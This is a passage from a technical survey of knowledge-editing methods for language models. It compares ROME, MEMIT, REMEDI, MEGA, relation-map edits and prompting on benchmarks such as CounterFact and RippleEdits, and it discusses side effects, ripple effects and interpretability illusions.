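The first column does little to distinguish the methods, because almost all score near 100 and ROME's optimization had trained the new value on the same prompt. In the other columns, fine-tuning carried over to reworded prompts but also changed the neighbours. Constrained fine-tuning changed the neighbours less but carried over poorly. ROME was the only method that did well on both, although it lowered the neighbours' score by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J.

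Relative probability is an easy criterion, but on the edited prompts in GPT-2 XL, ROME would also have done well if the new object had to be the top prediction. The new object's probability exceeded the old one's by 97.9 percentage points on average, so the gap must have been at least 50 points in about 96 per cent of cases, and an object with more than half the probability is necessarily the top prediction. On reworded prompts, the average gap was 62.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 74.1 in GPT-J, which is too small to draw the same conclusion.

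The generated texts show more clearly what an edit does. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL wrote that he worked with the surgeon Joseph Lister and, in response to another prompt, that he invented the first vaccine. It called the physicist Robert Millikan an astronomer both before and after the edit. Volunteers compared text from ROME and constrained fine-tuning on 50 facts, and were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's as more consistent with the new fact.

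The researchers also applied ROME at other tokens and layers. It worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized less well to reworded prompts, affected other subjects, or both.

### When edits accumulate

Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts and not as a practical way to update many of them. The update formula suggests one reason why edits could interfere with each other. After a first edit stores v₁ under the key k₁, a second edit with its own switch g₂ and vector δ₂ changes the first subject's output to

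v₁ + g₂(k₁)δ₂

The second calculation does not protect the first edit, because C comes from the original Wikipedia sample and includes no record of earlier edits. If g₂(k₁) is 0.01, one later edit barely changes the first edit's result, but a hundred such edits could add as much as a full edit if their vectors point in similar directions. These small changes would also accumulate for unedited subjects. This is an inference from the formula, and the size of the effect depends on how similar the keys and vectors are.

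MEMIT ("mass-editing memory in a transformer"), a successor to ROME, is designed to make many edits at once and spreads the change over several layers. Cao and colleagues applied it to layers 13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL and 4 to 8 in Llama-2-7B, but tested only one edit at a time. They regard large numbers of edits as an unsolved problem for their own activation method.

### Turning a description into an edit

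Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, compared activation edits with prompting more directly. Their method, REMEDI (short for "representation mediation"), takes a description such as "plays the oboe" and calculates a vector to add to the state of a person or thing:

s′ = s + Ah + d

Here s is the subject state, h is the average hidden state over the words of the description, and the matrix A and vector d are the same for every subject and attribute in a given test. Unlike a relation map, which covers one relation, REMEDI's map is trained on 5,000 examples that cover many attributes. Each example has a subject, a description and a word that the model should produce.

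The first term in the training objective raises the probability of the target word. A second term penalizes changes to the model's predictions for the words between the subject and the answer. When the edit has to override something the model already associates with the subject, a third term lowers the probability of the old answer.

In the first test, the researchers gave GPT-J a one-sentence biography of a person, identified only by first name, and then a prompt such as "Anita has the occupation of". They counted the answer as correct if the true occupation was the most probable of 28. GPT-J often ignored the biography. After a sentence about Anita's law office, for example, it called her a licensed practical nurse. The table gives the share of 5,000 test cases that each model got right.

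| Model | Biography in prompt | Biography and edit | Neither | Edit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 8% | 8% | 1% | 27% |
| GPT-J | 55% | 71% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B | 71% | 72% | 4% | 64% |

In the "edit only" column, the prompt omits the biography, but the researchers still used it to calculate the vector. GPT-J therefore received the same information in both cases, and it did better with the vector (66 per cent) than with the text (55 per cent).

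REMEDI had one advantage in this comparison because its map was trained on 5,000 biographies labelled with the correct occupations, while the prompt contained no labelled examples. Some of the gain may come from learning how biographies correspond to the 28 occupations, which the model might also have learned from labelled examples in the prompt.

The advantage also disappears in the larger model, Llama-2-13B, which did better with the text alone than with the vector alone. Adding the vector to the text hardly helped. GPT-2 XL could make almost no use of the text. The result for GPT-J thus depends on a weakness that better models have largely overcome. The researchers say that most of their prompts already worked in GPT-4 without REMEDI.

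### Overriding a known fact

The second test used CounterFact, so the new information contradicted what GPT-J had learned. Hernandez, Li and Andreas compared REMEDI with two text-based baselines on 5,000 facts outside the training set. One baseline placed a false sentence before the prompt. The other replaced the subject's name with that of a real subject that had the desired object, which is a version of oracle substitution that changes the text instead of a hidden state. The table also includes ROME.

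| Method | New object beats old (%) | Match with texts about real cases | Similarity to the original subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence in the prompt | 80.2 | 21.6 | 40.5 |
| Name of another subject | 79.9 | 33.0 | 7.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 43.0 | 27.0 |

The last two columns compare word frequencies. One measures how closely the generated text resembles Wikipedia passages about other subjects with the same object, and the other measures how closely the model's descriptions of the subject before and after the edit resemble each other.

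Prompting with the false sentence was the least effective at making the generated text fit the new fact, but it kept the subject's description closest to the original. REMEDI's larger changes can affect more than the intended fact. After REMEDI changed the mathematician Leonhard Euler's field to opera, GPT-J's text also gave his birthplace as Venice.

REMEDI's advantage over the false sentence may come from its training, which explicitly lowered the probability of the old object. The success criterion compares the new object with the old one, so REMEDI was trained on what the test measures. It also beat substituting a real subject, which suggests that its vectors exaggerate the new attribute. Consistent with this, the edit vectors on CounterFact were many times as long as the states they changed, and the edited state was sometimes more than twice as long as before.

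GPT-J's score of 80.2 per cent with a false sentence also contrasts with its result when Hernandez and colleagues told it twice that the capital of England is Oslo. In that experiment, the true object was the top prediction for only 2 per cent of prompts. The two scores use different criteria, but the wording probably matters too. In the Oslo experiment, the model could repeat an earlier sentence word for word. Copying was harder in the REMEDI test because the false sentence and the prompt expressed the relation in different words.

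REMEDI succeeded for 95.5 per cent of attributes that were absent from its training data, compared with 99.5 per cent of those that were present.

The published specificity scores are 79.1 for ROME and 100 for each of REMEDI, the false sentence and the substituted name. The researchers greatly overstate the damage when they conclude that ROME changes facts about related subjects about 21 per cent of the time. In Meng and colleagues' test, GPT-J scored only 83.0 before any edit, because it got some of the neighbouring facts wrong. An edit that never affects other subjects should therefore score about 83 by that measure, not 100. The real difference is probably closer to the 4 points that ROME lost in the original test.

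Another reason for caution about the ROME row is that its fluency score and its score for matching real texts are identical to those Meng and colleagues published for GPT-J. Their figures came from 2,000 facts, while REMEDI's came from 5,000. If the REMEDI researchers copied part of the row, that part does not describe the same facts as the rest of the table.

### Prompting and steering in newer models

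Prompting should work better in chat models, which are trained to follow instructions, than in the models tested here, which had no such special training. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with activation steering in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It tested how well each method brought a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into an answer, whatever the user had asked for. It did not test changing facts about entities, so it can show how well models respond to prompts and vectors but not which method would make a model say that Miles Davis was a guitarist.

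For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. A judge model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, for relevance to the user's request, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any score is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5 overall. The researchers chose the strength of each vector on half of the user requests and tested the vector at that strength on the other half.

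| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 / 0.73 | 1.08 / 1.07 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning of the weights (LoRA) | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.63 / 0.51 | 0.63 / 0.40 |
| Difference between average states | 0.30 / 0.18 | 0.32 / 0.16 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Linear classifier | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.11 / 0.10 |

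Each cell gives results for two layers. The prompting scores also differ between layers because each layer has its own list of 500 concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns without labels to represent hidden states as combinations of a few directions from a large collection.

Prompting improved considerably in the larger model, while the steering methods did not. Strengthening a vector also made the answers less relevant to the request, so researchers could not close the gap just by using a stronger vector. The difference between average states was among the best methods for detecting concepts in text, but it scored low on steering. Chanin and colleagues had found a similar gap between recognition and editing with the averaged states of cities.

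Sparse autoencoders may do better than these scores suggest. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose their directions using topic tags on Stack Exchange posts instead of automatically generated descriptions. On Gemma-2-9B, steering then scored close to what Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but still below prompting. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of concepts. The researchers kept at most the 50 best-matching topic-direction pairs from each forum and layer, whereas someone who wants to steer a model usually has a particular concept in mind. Prompting also scored higher on these topics than in the original test.

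Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is hard to beat because developers trained the model to respond to prompts, and they describe steering as a controlled form of damage. That seems a fair description of steering's practical value in these tests. Activation edits remain valuable as experiments, since a prompt that produces the right answer gives little evidence about which internal state was responsible.

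### Activation steering for individual facts

The 2026 study by Cao and colleagues is the closest to a common test. They applied several methods to the same 120 edits from CounterFact, in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. The prompting method, in-context editing, puts the new fact into the prompt. SAKE, an activation method from 2025, learns an affine map that turns the model's states for prompts about the old fact into states like those for the new one. It applies the map at the last layer.

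Cao and colleagues' method, MEGA, learns a similar map but applies it where attention outputs enter the hidden state, over a range of middle and late layers. Both SAKE and MEGA have a scope detector, a separate component that checks whether a prompt concerns the edited fact. If the prompt is unrelated, the model runs unchanged.

The table gives percentages for GPT-2 XL first and Llama-2-7B second. The doubt tests use prompts that question the new fact or express uncertainty about it.

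| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Unrelated facts kept | First doubt test | Second doubt test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 / 100 | 80 / 81 | 86 / 91 | 36 / 3 | 7 / 41 |
| MEMIT | 81 / 100 | 45 / 83 | 99 / 94 | 25 / 12 | 3 / 54 |
| In-context editing | 99 / 100 | 70 / 89 | 17 / 34 | 6 / 0 | 1 / 5 |
| SAKE | 99 / 98 | 85 / 83 | 83 / 84 | 99 / 92 | 99 / 96 |
| MEGA | 99 / 99 | 93 / 91 | 87 / 89 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 97 |

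MEGA's overall average is slightly higher than SAKE's and far higher than those of the methods without a scope detector, but most of its advantage over ROME comes from the doubt tests. Without them, MEGA averages 93 and ROME 89 on GPT-2 XL, and MEGA averages 93 and ROME 91 on Llama-2-7B. These gaps are small given that there were only 120 edits. The researchers also selected the best range of layers for each model and dataset, which would favour MEGA if they did so on the same edits.

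In-context editing has a specificity of only 17 per cent in GPT-2 XL, whereas the false sentence in the REMEDI comparison scored 100, probably because the tests measure different things. A sentence about Miles Davis can affect an answer about someone else if it stays in the conversation, but not if it is absent from that prompt. Inverted-map edits likewise seem perfectly specific if a researcher adds the vector only when the prompt mentions the right subject. ROME has to identify such prompts through its key, and MEGA through its scope detector.

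The methods ranked differently in a second test, on 120 edits about well-known entities. ROME made the intended change in 96 per cent of cases in GPT-2 XL and 99 per cent in Llama-2-7B. In-context editing succeeded in 96 and 93 per cent, MEGA in 80 and 82, and SAKE in only 45 and 47. This dataset mainly measures whether an edit spreads to facts that depend on it. MEGA and SAKE tied for the highest average across its five measures in GPT-2 XL, but ROME had the highest in Llama-2-7B.

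MEGA's results therefore do not show that activation edits are generally better than weight edits. They also provide no evidence about relation maps, because MEGA and SAKE fit their maps to states for the old and new versions of a fact, while an inverted-map edit is computed from the formula for a whole relation.

### What each method requires

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that activation steering should be considered a way to adapt a model, alongside prompting and fine-tuning. They compare the three by criteria such as reversibility and the amount of data required. Prompts and activation edits are easy to undo, but fine-tuning is not. Prompting needs the least data, but its results can depend on the prompt's wording and the order of its examples. The table makes a similar comparison of the methods for editing facts.

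| Method | What it needs | How long the effect lasts | Main success criterion | Available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted-map edit | Access to hidden states and derivatives, about eight known facts for the relation, and an output state for the new object | The run in which someone adds the vector | New object is the top prediction | 81% on GPT-J, averaged over relations (Hernandez and colleagues) |
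| ROME | Access to weights, statistics on keys, and an optimization for each fact | Until someone reverses or overwrites the change | New object beats the old one, also after rewording and without changing neighbours | CounterFact, by Meng and colleagues; a smaller test by Cao and colleagues |
| REMEDI | Access to hidden states, thousands of training examples, then only a description of the attribute | The run in which someone adds the vector | Right occupation out of 28; new object beats the old one | Biographies and CounterFact, by Hernandez, Li and Andreas |
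| MEGA | Access to hidden states, prompts for the old and new facts, and a scope detector | As long as the added component remains active | Model gives the new object, also after rewording or expressions of doubt | 120 edits from each of two datasets, by Cao and colleagues |
| Prompting | Only the ability to write text to the model | As long as the text remains in the prompt | Depends on the study | CounterFact, by Hernandez, Li and Andreas and by Cao and colleagues; concepts, by Wu and colleagues |

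The scores in the last column cannot be used to rank the methods. For example, inverted-map edits scored 81 per cent and ROME scored 99.9 per cent, both on GPT-J, but the two tests used different facts and different success criteria, and ROME was optimized on the prompts used to test it.

A fair comparison would test every method on the same facts, all known to the model, with the same new objects. It would score answers to prompts that none of the methods had used, by both top-1 success and relative probability. To measure specificity, researchers would have to leave each edit in place while asking about other subjects. For an inverted-map edit, they would first need a rule for when to add the vector. Hernandez and colleagues' experiments did not require one because every prompt was about the edited subject.

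## What else changes when one attribute is edited

If an edit makes a model treat Miles Davis as a guitarist, the model should still give Alton as his birthplace but no longer call him a brass player. An edit can fail by changing attributes unrelated to the instrument or by leaving facts that depend on it unchanged.

### The side effect on a second relation

Suppose that instruments and birthplaces each have a relation map that takes the same subject state. Let W be the matrix for instruments, and M and b₂ the matrix and bias for birthplaces (M is now part of a relation map, not an MLP matrix). The birthplace map gives Ms + b₂ before the edit and M(s + Δs) + b₂ after it. Subtracting the first from the second gives the side effect:

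MΔs

The side effect MΔs is zero only if M maps Δs to zero. For an inverted-map edit, Δs is W†(o′ − o), so the side effect is MW†(o′ − o). If both relations had the same matrix, this would be WW†(o′ − o), which is the whole requested change except for the components that the low-rank inverse discards. The edit would then shift the second relation's output as far as the first's.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, W has diagonal entries 2 and 0.01, and the subject state is (1, 1). The rank-one inverse gives the step (1, 0), and the full inverse gives (1, 10). A second relation that multiplies the state by the row (0.5, 3) outputs 3.5 before the edit.

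| Step | Change in the first relation's output | Change in the second relation's output |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-one inverse, (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.5 |
| Full inverse, (1, 10) | (2, 0.10) | 30.5 |
| Corrected step, (1, −1/6) | (2, −0.002) | 0 |

The full inverse moves the state far along a coordinate that barely affects the first relation but strongly affects the second. A low-rank inverse avoids this large move, but it still changes the second relation through the coordinate that both relations use.

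The corrected step in the last row removes the side effect while barely changing the intended edit. Its second coordinate, x, solves 0.5 × 1 + 3x = 0, and W's output barely depends on that coordinate. The same calculation is possible in a real model, but it would need a map for every attribute worth protecting, and Hernandez and colleagues do not report trying it.

A side effect changes an answer only if it is large enough to make another word the top prediction. If the second answer in the example changed once the output passed 5, the rank-one step, which gives 4.0, would not change it, but the full inverse, which gives 34, would. The length of the step matters too. In GPT-J, the researchers apply a step 2.25 times as long as the derived one, which makes every side effect predicted by the formula 2.25 times as large.

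Some overlap is likely even between unrelated attributes. The best edits to instruments used 198 of GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions. If another relation depended on 198 directions chosen at random, about 5 per cent of the editing step's squared length would lie along them, so that part of the step would be about 22 per cent as long as the whole. Relations that depend on the same features of a subject should overlap much more.

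Hernandez and colleagues report no systematic test of the edited subjects' other attributes. They read sample continuations for unexpected side effects and concluded that the edits preserved the model's fluency. These samples are also weak evidence of whether the edits changed dependent facts. Once GPT-J has named Google as Siri's creator, it can mention Google Maps just because the word "Google" is in the text.

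### Applying one relation's map to another's subjects

Christ and colleagues measured how far relation maps are interchangeable, though they did not edit anything. They applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and counted how often the top prediction was the first token of the correct object. For example, they used the map for the gender that a model associates with occupations to predict the gender it associates with university degrees.

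On the original 47 relations, most maps worked best for their own relation and poorly for others, but several scored above 70 per cent on another relation. Some of this overlap is superficial. For example, the map for a word's first letter also did well on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

The researchers assembled 79 relations, choosing many that shared a property. The maps for the genders associated with occupations, degrees and character traits were interchangeable, scoring around 65 per cent in every combination. The occupation map did better on character traits than the traits' own map. Maps that output countries formed another group, which included the countries of cities and landmarks and the birthplaces associated with first names. Maps scored zero on relations from groups that shared no property with their own. The same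 groups appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

Christ and colleagues conclude that a relation map mostly extracts a broad property, such as "country", rather than representing one specific relation. An edit made with such a map should therefore affect any other attribute of the subject that involves the same property. The inside and outside colours of fruit may be an example, since the map for each colour predicted the other about as well as its own. An edit that makes the model say a fruit's skin is green would probably also change what it says about the flesh. This prediction is weak, however, because both maps scored only about 30 per cent.

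Capitals and largest cities are a stronger case. In Rohweder and colleagues' test, the map for capitals worked just as well when its W was replaced with the one for largest cities. If these matrices respond to the same features of a country, an edit that changes the model's answer for France's capital would probably also change its answer for France's largest city.

Intuition does not reliably predict which attributes overlap. The researchers expected all the gender relations to form one group, but the maps for named people, such as actors and athletes, formed a separate group from the maps for roles. The relations they had grouped under "age" did not overlap at all.

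A low score doesn't guarantee that an edit is safe, because M can respond strongly to the edit direction and still predict the wrong object. The bias may also be wrong for the new subjects, although it doesn't affect MΔs.

Another of their experiments suggests that even dissimilar relations share many directions. They trained compact networks to produce the maps for all 47 relations. Separate matrices for these maps have about 788 million parameters, but networks with fewer than a million reached higher faithfulness than the Jacobian maps. In a network that small, all the maps must receive the subject state through the same 100 or fewer directions, because the next size they tried, 300, would need more than a million parameters for this step alone. Two maps could still use different directions among the 100, and the networks' faithfulness was much lower on new subjects. But with so few shared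 directions, it would be surprising if MΔs were zero for most pairs of relations.

### Penalizing changes to other facts

An edit can also include a penalty for side effects from the start. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, illustrate this with one edit, which changes the name of Barack Obama's spouse in Qwen2.5-7B. They add a vector δ to the state at his name in an early layer and adjust it by gradient descent to minimize

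λₐLₐ + λₚLₚ + λ₂‖δ‖

Lₐ is low when the model answers four prompts about his wife with the new name. Lₚ is low when its answers to six other prompts stay the same, including those about his birthplace, his party and the name of his daughter Sasha. The last term keeps the vector short, and the λs set the weight of each term.

Unlike an inverted-map edit, this method needs no linear formula for any relation. But it directly protects only the facts on the list, which someone has to choose. Yona and colleagues present the edit as a single-case study, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

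### Testing ripple effects

Editing one fact should also change some others. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these changes ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test. The table shows each kind for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | What should be true after the edit | Does the prompt name Prince? |
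|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | No |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | Yes |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | No |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | By another name |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Yes |
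| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | Yes |

The last column matters for inverted-map edits, which change the state at the subject's last token. A prompt that asks about Carminowe's siblings without naming him has no such token, so the edit cannot affect the answer. ROME has the same limitation. When the prompt names Carminowe, MΔs should be zero for his mother but should produce a specific new answer for his siblings' professions.

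Replacing a subject's whole state with that of another real subject updates the facts that depend on the edited attribute, but it also changes unrelated facts. For example, replacing Miles Davis's state with Cat Stevens's would make everything that depends on the instrument fit the guitar, but it would also give Davis Stevens's birthplace. A smaller change to the state might preserve the birthplace but fail to update the dependent facts.

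The benchmark covers 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with an average of 19 to 27 test questions per edit. Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only questions to which the model gave the original answer before the edit. An answer counted as correct if the expected name appeared within 20 generated tokens. The table gives GPT-2 XL's average accuracy across the three sets, in per cent.

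| Method | Relation specificity | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.6 | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
| MEMIT | 39.1 | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| MEND | 34.4 | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 |

The relation specificity scores are the most worrying for anyone who wants to change a single attribute. They measure how often the model still correctly answers questions about the subject's other attributes. The model answered all of these questions correctly before the edit, so an edit without side effects would score 100. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL got about three in five wrong. ROME barely affected neighbouring subjects on CounterFact, so a method can have little effect on neighbouring subjects and still damage the model's other answers about the edited subject.

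One possible reason is that ROME's penalty for unwanted changes covers only one kind of prompt, such as "Miles Davis is a". An inverted-map edit changes the same subject state without that penalty, so it might do similar damage. RippleEdits would test this well, but Cohen and colleagues applied it only to weight edits and prompting.

Weight edits scored between 38 and 66 per cent on average across models and sets. On aliases, they scored at least 86.8 per cent in every setting. In-context editing, which begins the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, had the best overall scores, beating ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA-7B. But GPT-3 with in-context editing answered only 31 to 69 per cent of the logical generalization questions correctly, partly because it often declined to answer.

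Most of the failures were new errors rather than unchanged answers. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each combination of three models and two methods. In at least 68 per cent of them, the model no longer output the original object, but gave a wrong or irrelevant answer or a statement that it did not know.

Logical generalization was much harder for popular subjects. ROME's accuracy on GPT-J was 53.8 per cent for random facts and 5.5 per cent for facts about popular subjects. The researchers suggest that this is because a well-known subject has more facts that an edit should change. Popular subjects have an average of 115 facts each in Wikidata, the database behind the benchmark, compared with 13 for random subjects. Merullo and colleagues found that inverted-map edits succeed most often when a subject and its object appear together frequently in the training data, so the facts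 that are easiest to change may also be the ones whose related facts are hardest to keep consistent.

### Later work on ripple effects

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations in the model's latent space, the space of its internal vectors. The formula MΔs suggests something similar, since an edit affects whatever depends on the same directions.

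*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examines a similar effect in weight edits. It compares the gradients of two facts, which give the weight changes that would make each fact more probable. If the gradients point in similar directions, a small change that makes one fact more probable will do the same for the other. The paper tests whether this similarity predicts how well ROME and MEMIT edits spread to related facts on RippleEdits.

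Logical generalization remains difficult. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls it the most challenging category and uses logical rules to extend an edit to the facts that follow from it.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the benchmark to models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. On 100 edits about popular subjects, these models scored within or above the range set by LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. But each score covers only the edits that succeeded, and that number ranged from 18 to 99, so a method that succeeds only on easy edits could appear to spread them well.

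### Edits that spread through a family tree

Whether an edit spreads may also depend on how the model represents relations. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* by training small transformers from scratch on 1,000 invented families. Each family had ten members connected by eight relations, such as husband, mother and son. For half of the families, they left out the father and mother relations, which the model could work out from the others.

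Many language models learn that A is B's parent but cannot infer that B is A's child, a failure known as the reversal curse. All 27 models in one study learned the training facts perfectly. With little weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, none could reliably infer the missing parents. With more weight decay, some inferred them almost perfectly, while others still failed.

Kim and colleagues then looked for three kinds of structure in the models' hidden states. The linear probe was a relation map estimated from Jacobians, as in the original method. The translational probe added a fixed offset to the subject's state to reach the object's state. The bilinear probe gave each possible pair of subject s and object o a score:

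score = sᵀMᵣo

Here Mᵣ is a matrix for relation r, and true facts should score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. Transposing the matrix reverses the relation, because sᵀMᵣo equals oᵀMᵣᵀs, so the transposed matrix for "husband" gives "wife". Multiplying matrices combines relations. For example, multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "husband" gives "father", the mother's husband.

In a model that had overcome the reversal curse, the bilinear probe's accuracy peaked above 95 per cent in the middle layers. The transposed and multiplied matrices also worked well there. The linear and translational probes stayed near or below 33 per cent, the score a probe would get by identifying the family and relation but guessing the member. All three probes did poorly in a model that still had the reversal curse.

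The researchers made 50 edits to each model, each giving a woman a new husband. They fine-tuned one MLP output matrix at a time, so these were weight edits, not inverted-map edits. They then checked whether three dependent facts had changed to match: who the new husband's wife was, who her children's father was, and who the new husband's children were.

Both kinds of model learned the new husband almost perfectly. The change usually spread to the dependent facts in models without the reversal curse, but almost never in models with it. The models without the curse also preserved unrelated facts better, such as who was whose brother. A model can therefore update dependent facts while preserving unrelated ones, at least in a small, orderly world.

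Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear probe correlated closely with how well edits spread (R² = 0.939). But the researchers did not remove the bilinear structure to see whether edits would stop spreading, so weight decay might have produced both the structure and the better edits. It is also uncertain whether large models trained on ordinary text have this structure, and the researchers doubt that such models represent all knowledge in one way.

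The linear probe's poor results also matter for relation maps, because the models whose edits spread best had no accurate relation maps. A faithful map is therefore not necessary for consistent editing. The comparison somewhat favours the bilinear probe, which used data on 1,250 people, while the relation maps used ten examples per relation. However, the researchers chose ten after also trying 100 and 500.

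Edits spread best when made in layers 1 to 4 of the 12, although the bilinear structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to be made while the model is still forming its representation of the person. Inverted-map edits in GPT-J also worked best in early layers.

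## Whether a successful edit shows that the model uses the relation map

Hernandez and colleagues used their edits mainly as evidence about how GPT-J works. A relation map could predict the model's answers without describing how the model arrives at them. The researchers raised this possibility themselves and used the edits to rule it out. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- The map predicts the model's answers for subjects outside the eight examples behind it.
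- A change calculated from the map's inverse alters the answer about as often as inserting the state of a real subject with the desired object.
- Therefore, the map describes the model's own computation.

A successful edit is evidence, but not proof, that the model uses the relation map. Edits should work if the map describes the model's computation, but they could also work for other reasons.

The conclusion can also mean three things. The weakest claim is that later layers respond to the edit direction, which successful edits show directly. A stronger claim is that the model's ordinary answers depend on what the subject state contains along that direction. In activation patching terms, this is a claim about necessity, while a successful edit shows only sufficiency. The strongest claim is that some of the model's components together carry out the multiplication by W. Hernandez and colleagues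 provide no direct evidence for either of the two stronger claims.

### How much a successful edit tests

W is a derivative of the model's function. In any smooth network and for any relation, a small enough step from the subject at which the researchers calculated W must move the output as W predicts. A tiny edit that moved the output in the right direction would therefore not be evidence for or against linearity.

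The actual edits are a stronger test because W comes from other subjects and the step is long. Their success suggests that the derivative is similar across subjects and stays useful over a long distance, which is most of what "approximately linear" means here.

However, a successful edit is much stronger evidence that the map gives the right direction than that it predicts the right distance, because Hernandez and colleagues lengthened the step and top-1 success does not penalize overshooting. The average score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they tuned the layers and ranks for edit success.

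Edits also work for some relations where the map predicts poorly. In 9 of the 46 relations with published scores, the map matches fewer than half of the model's answers, yet more than half of the edits succeed. For tools and the tasks they perform, the map matches 29 per cent of the answers and 76 per cent of the edits succeed. An edit can succeed with a less accurate map than a prediction needs, so the two scores are compatible. But the argument's first premise is false for these relations, so the argument cannot support its conclusion about them.

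### An attribute that the answer ignores

The first premise has good support for other relations. The maps were much less faithful when applied to the subject's raw token vector, before the early layers had enriched it, so they use information that the model adds and don't just recognize names. They also worked about as well on subject states from text that contained only the subject, so GPT-J had put the attribute into the state before the text mentioned the relation.

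But the model does not always use an attribute that a map can read. Hernandez and colleagues showed this with their attribute lens, which applies a relation map to a hidden state and decodes the result into words. They used it on the prompts that repeat a falsehood, such as the claim that England's capital is Oslo.

| Prompt | Model gives the true object | Lens ranks it first | Lens ranks it in the top three |
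|---|---|---|---|
| States the falsehood twice | 2% | 54% | 71% |
| States it once, then asks for an exact repetition | 3% | 63% | 78% |

The map could often still decode "London" from the state at the last "England", even though the model answered "Oslo", presumably by copying it from the text. The map might describe a computation that the model uses for ordinary prompts but not for these. Any claim that the model uses a representation therefore has to specify which prompts it covers.

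### The right answer through an unused direction

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how an intervention can produce the intended answer without changing the part of the network that normally determines it. They study subspace patching, a form of activation patching that copies only the component of a state along one or more chosen directions.

They illustrate the problem with a toy network, which we can relabel to fit the running example. Let x be −1 for trumpeters and 1 for guitarists. The network has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its score is

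score = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

A negative score means "trumpet" and a positive one means "guitar". The first unit is correlated with the instrument but has no effect on the score. The second can strongly affect the score, but it is zero for every musician. The third carries the information that the network uses.

Suppose a researcher copies parts of Cat Stevens's state into a run on Miles Davis.

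| What the researcher copies | Davis's units afterwards | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | trumpet |
| h₁ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 | trumpet |
| h₂ | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | trumpet |
| Both h₁ and h₂ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 | trumpet |
| The component along the diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 | guitar |
| h₃ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | guitar |

Copying both h₁ and h₂ does nothing, but copying only the component along the diagonal between them gives the same score as copying h₃. The two musicians differ along the diagonal only because they differ in h₁. Copying this component changes h₁ and h₂ by equal amounts, so h₂ takes a value that no musician has, which reverses the answer. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because a researcher who saw only the last two rows would conclude that the network stores the instrument in both places.

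They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence containing two names with the name that has appeared only once. They trained a direction to carry information about the order of the names, first in the MLP activations of layer 8 and then in the hidden state after that layer. The figures give the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. When the reduction is above 100 per cent, the patch usually reverses the preference.

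| What the researchers copied | MLP activations | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the inert part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, and copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In this model, the MLP's second matrix reduces 3,072 values to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions before it are inert, with no effect on the output. The hidden-state direction passed both checks. The researchers say hidden states are less prone to the illusion because every update at a position passes through them, so no separate route at that position bypasses the patch.

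Results were similar for facts about entities. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained MLP directions that changed answers such as the Eiffel Tower's city from Paris to Rome. Removing the inert part of these directions again eliminated the effect, and copying the whole activation had a negligible effect.

### The objection to calling it an illusion

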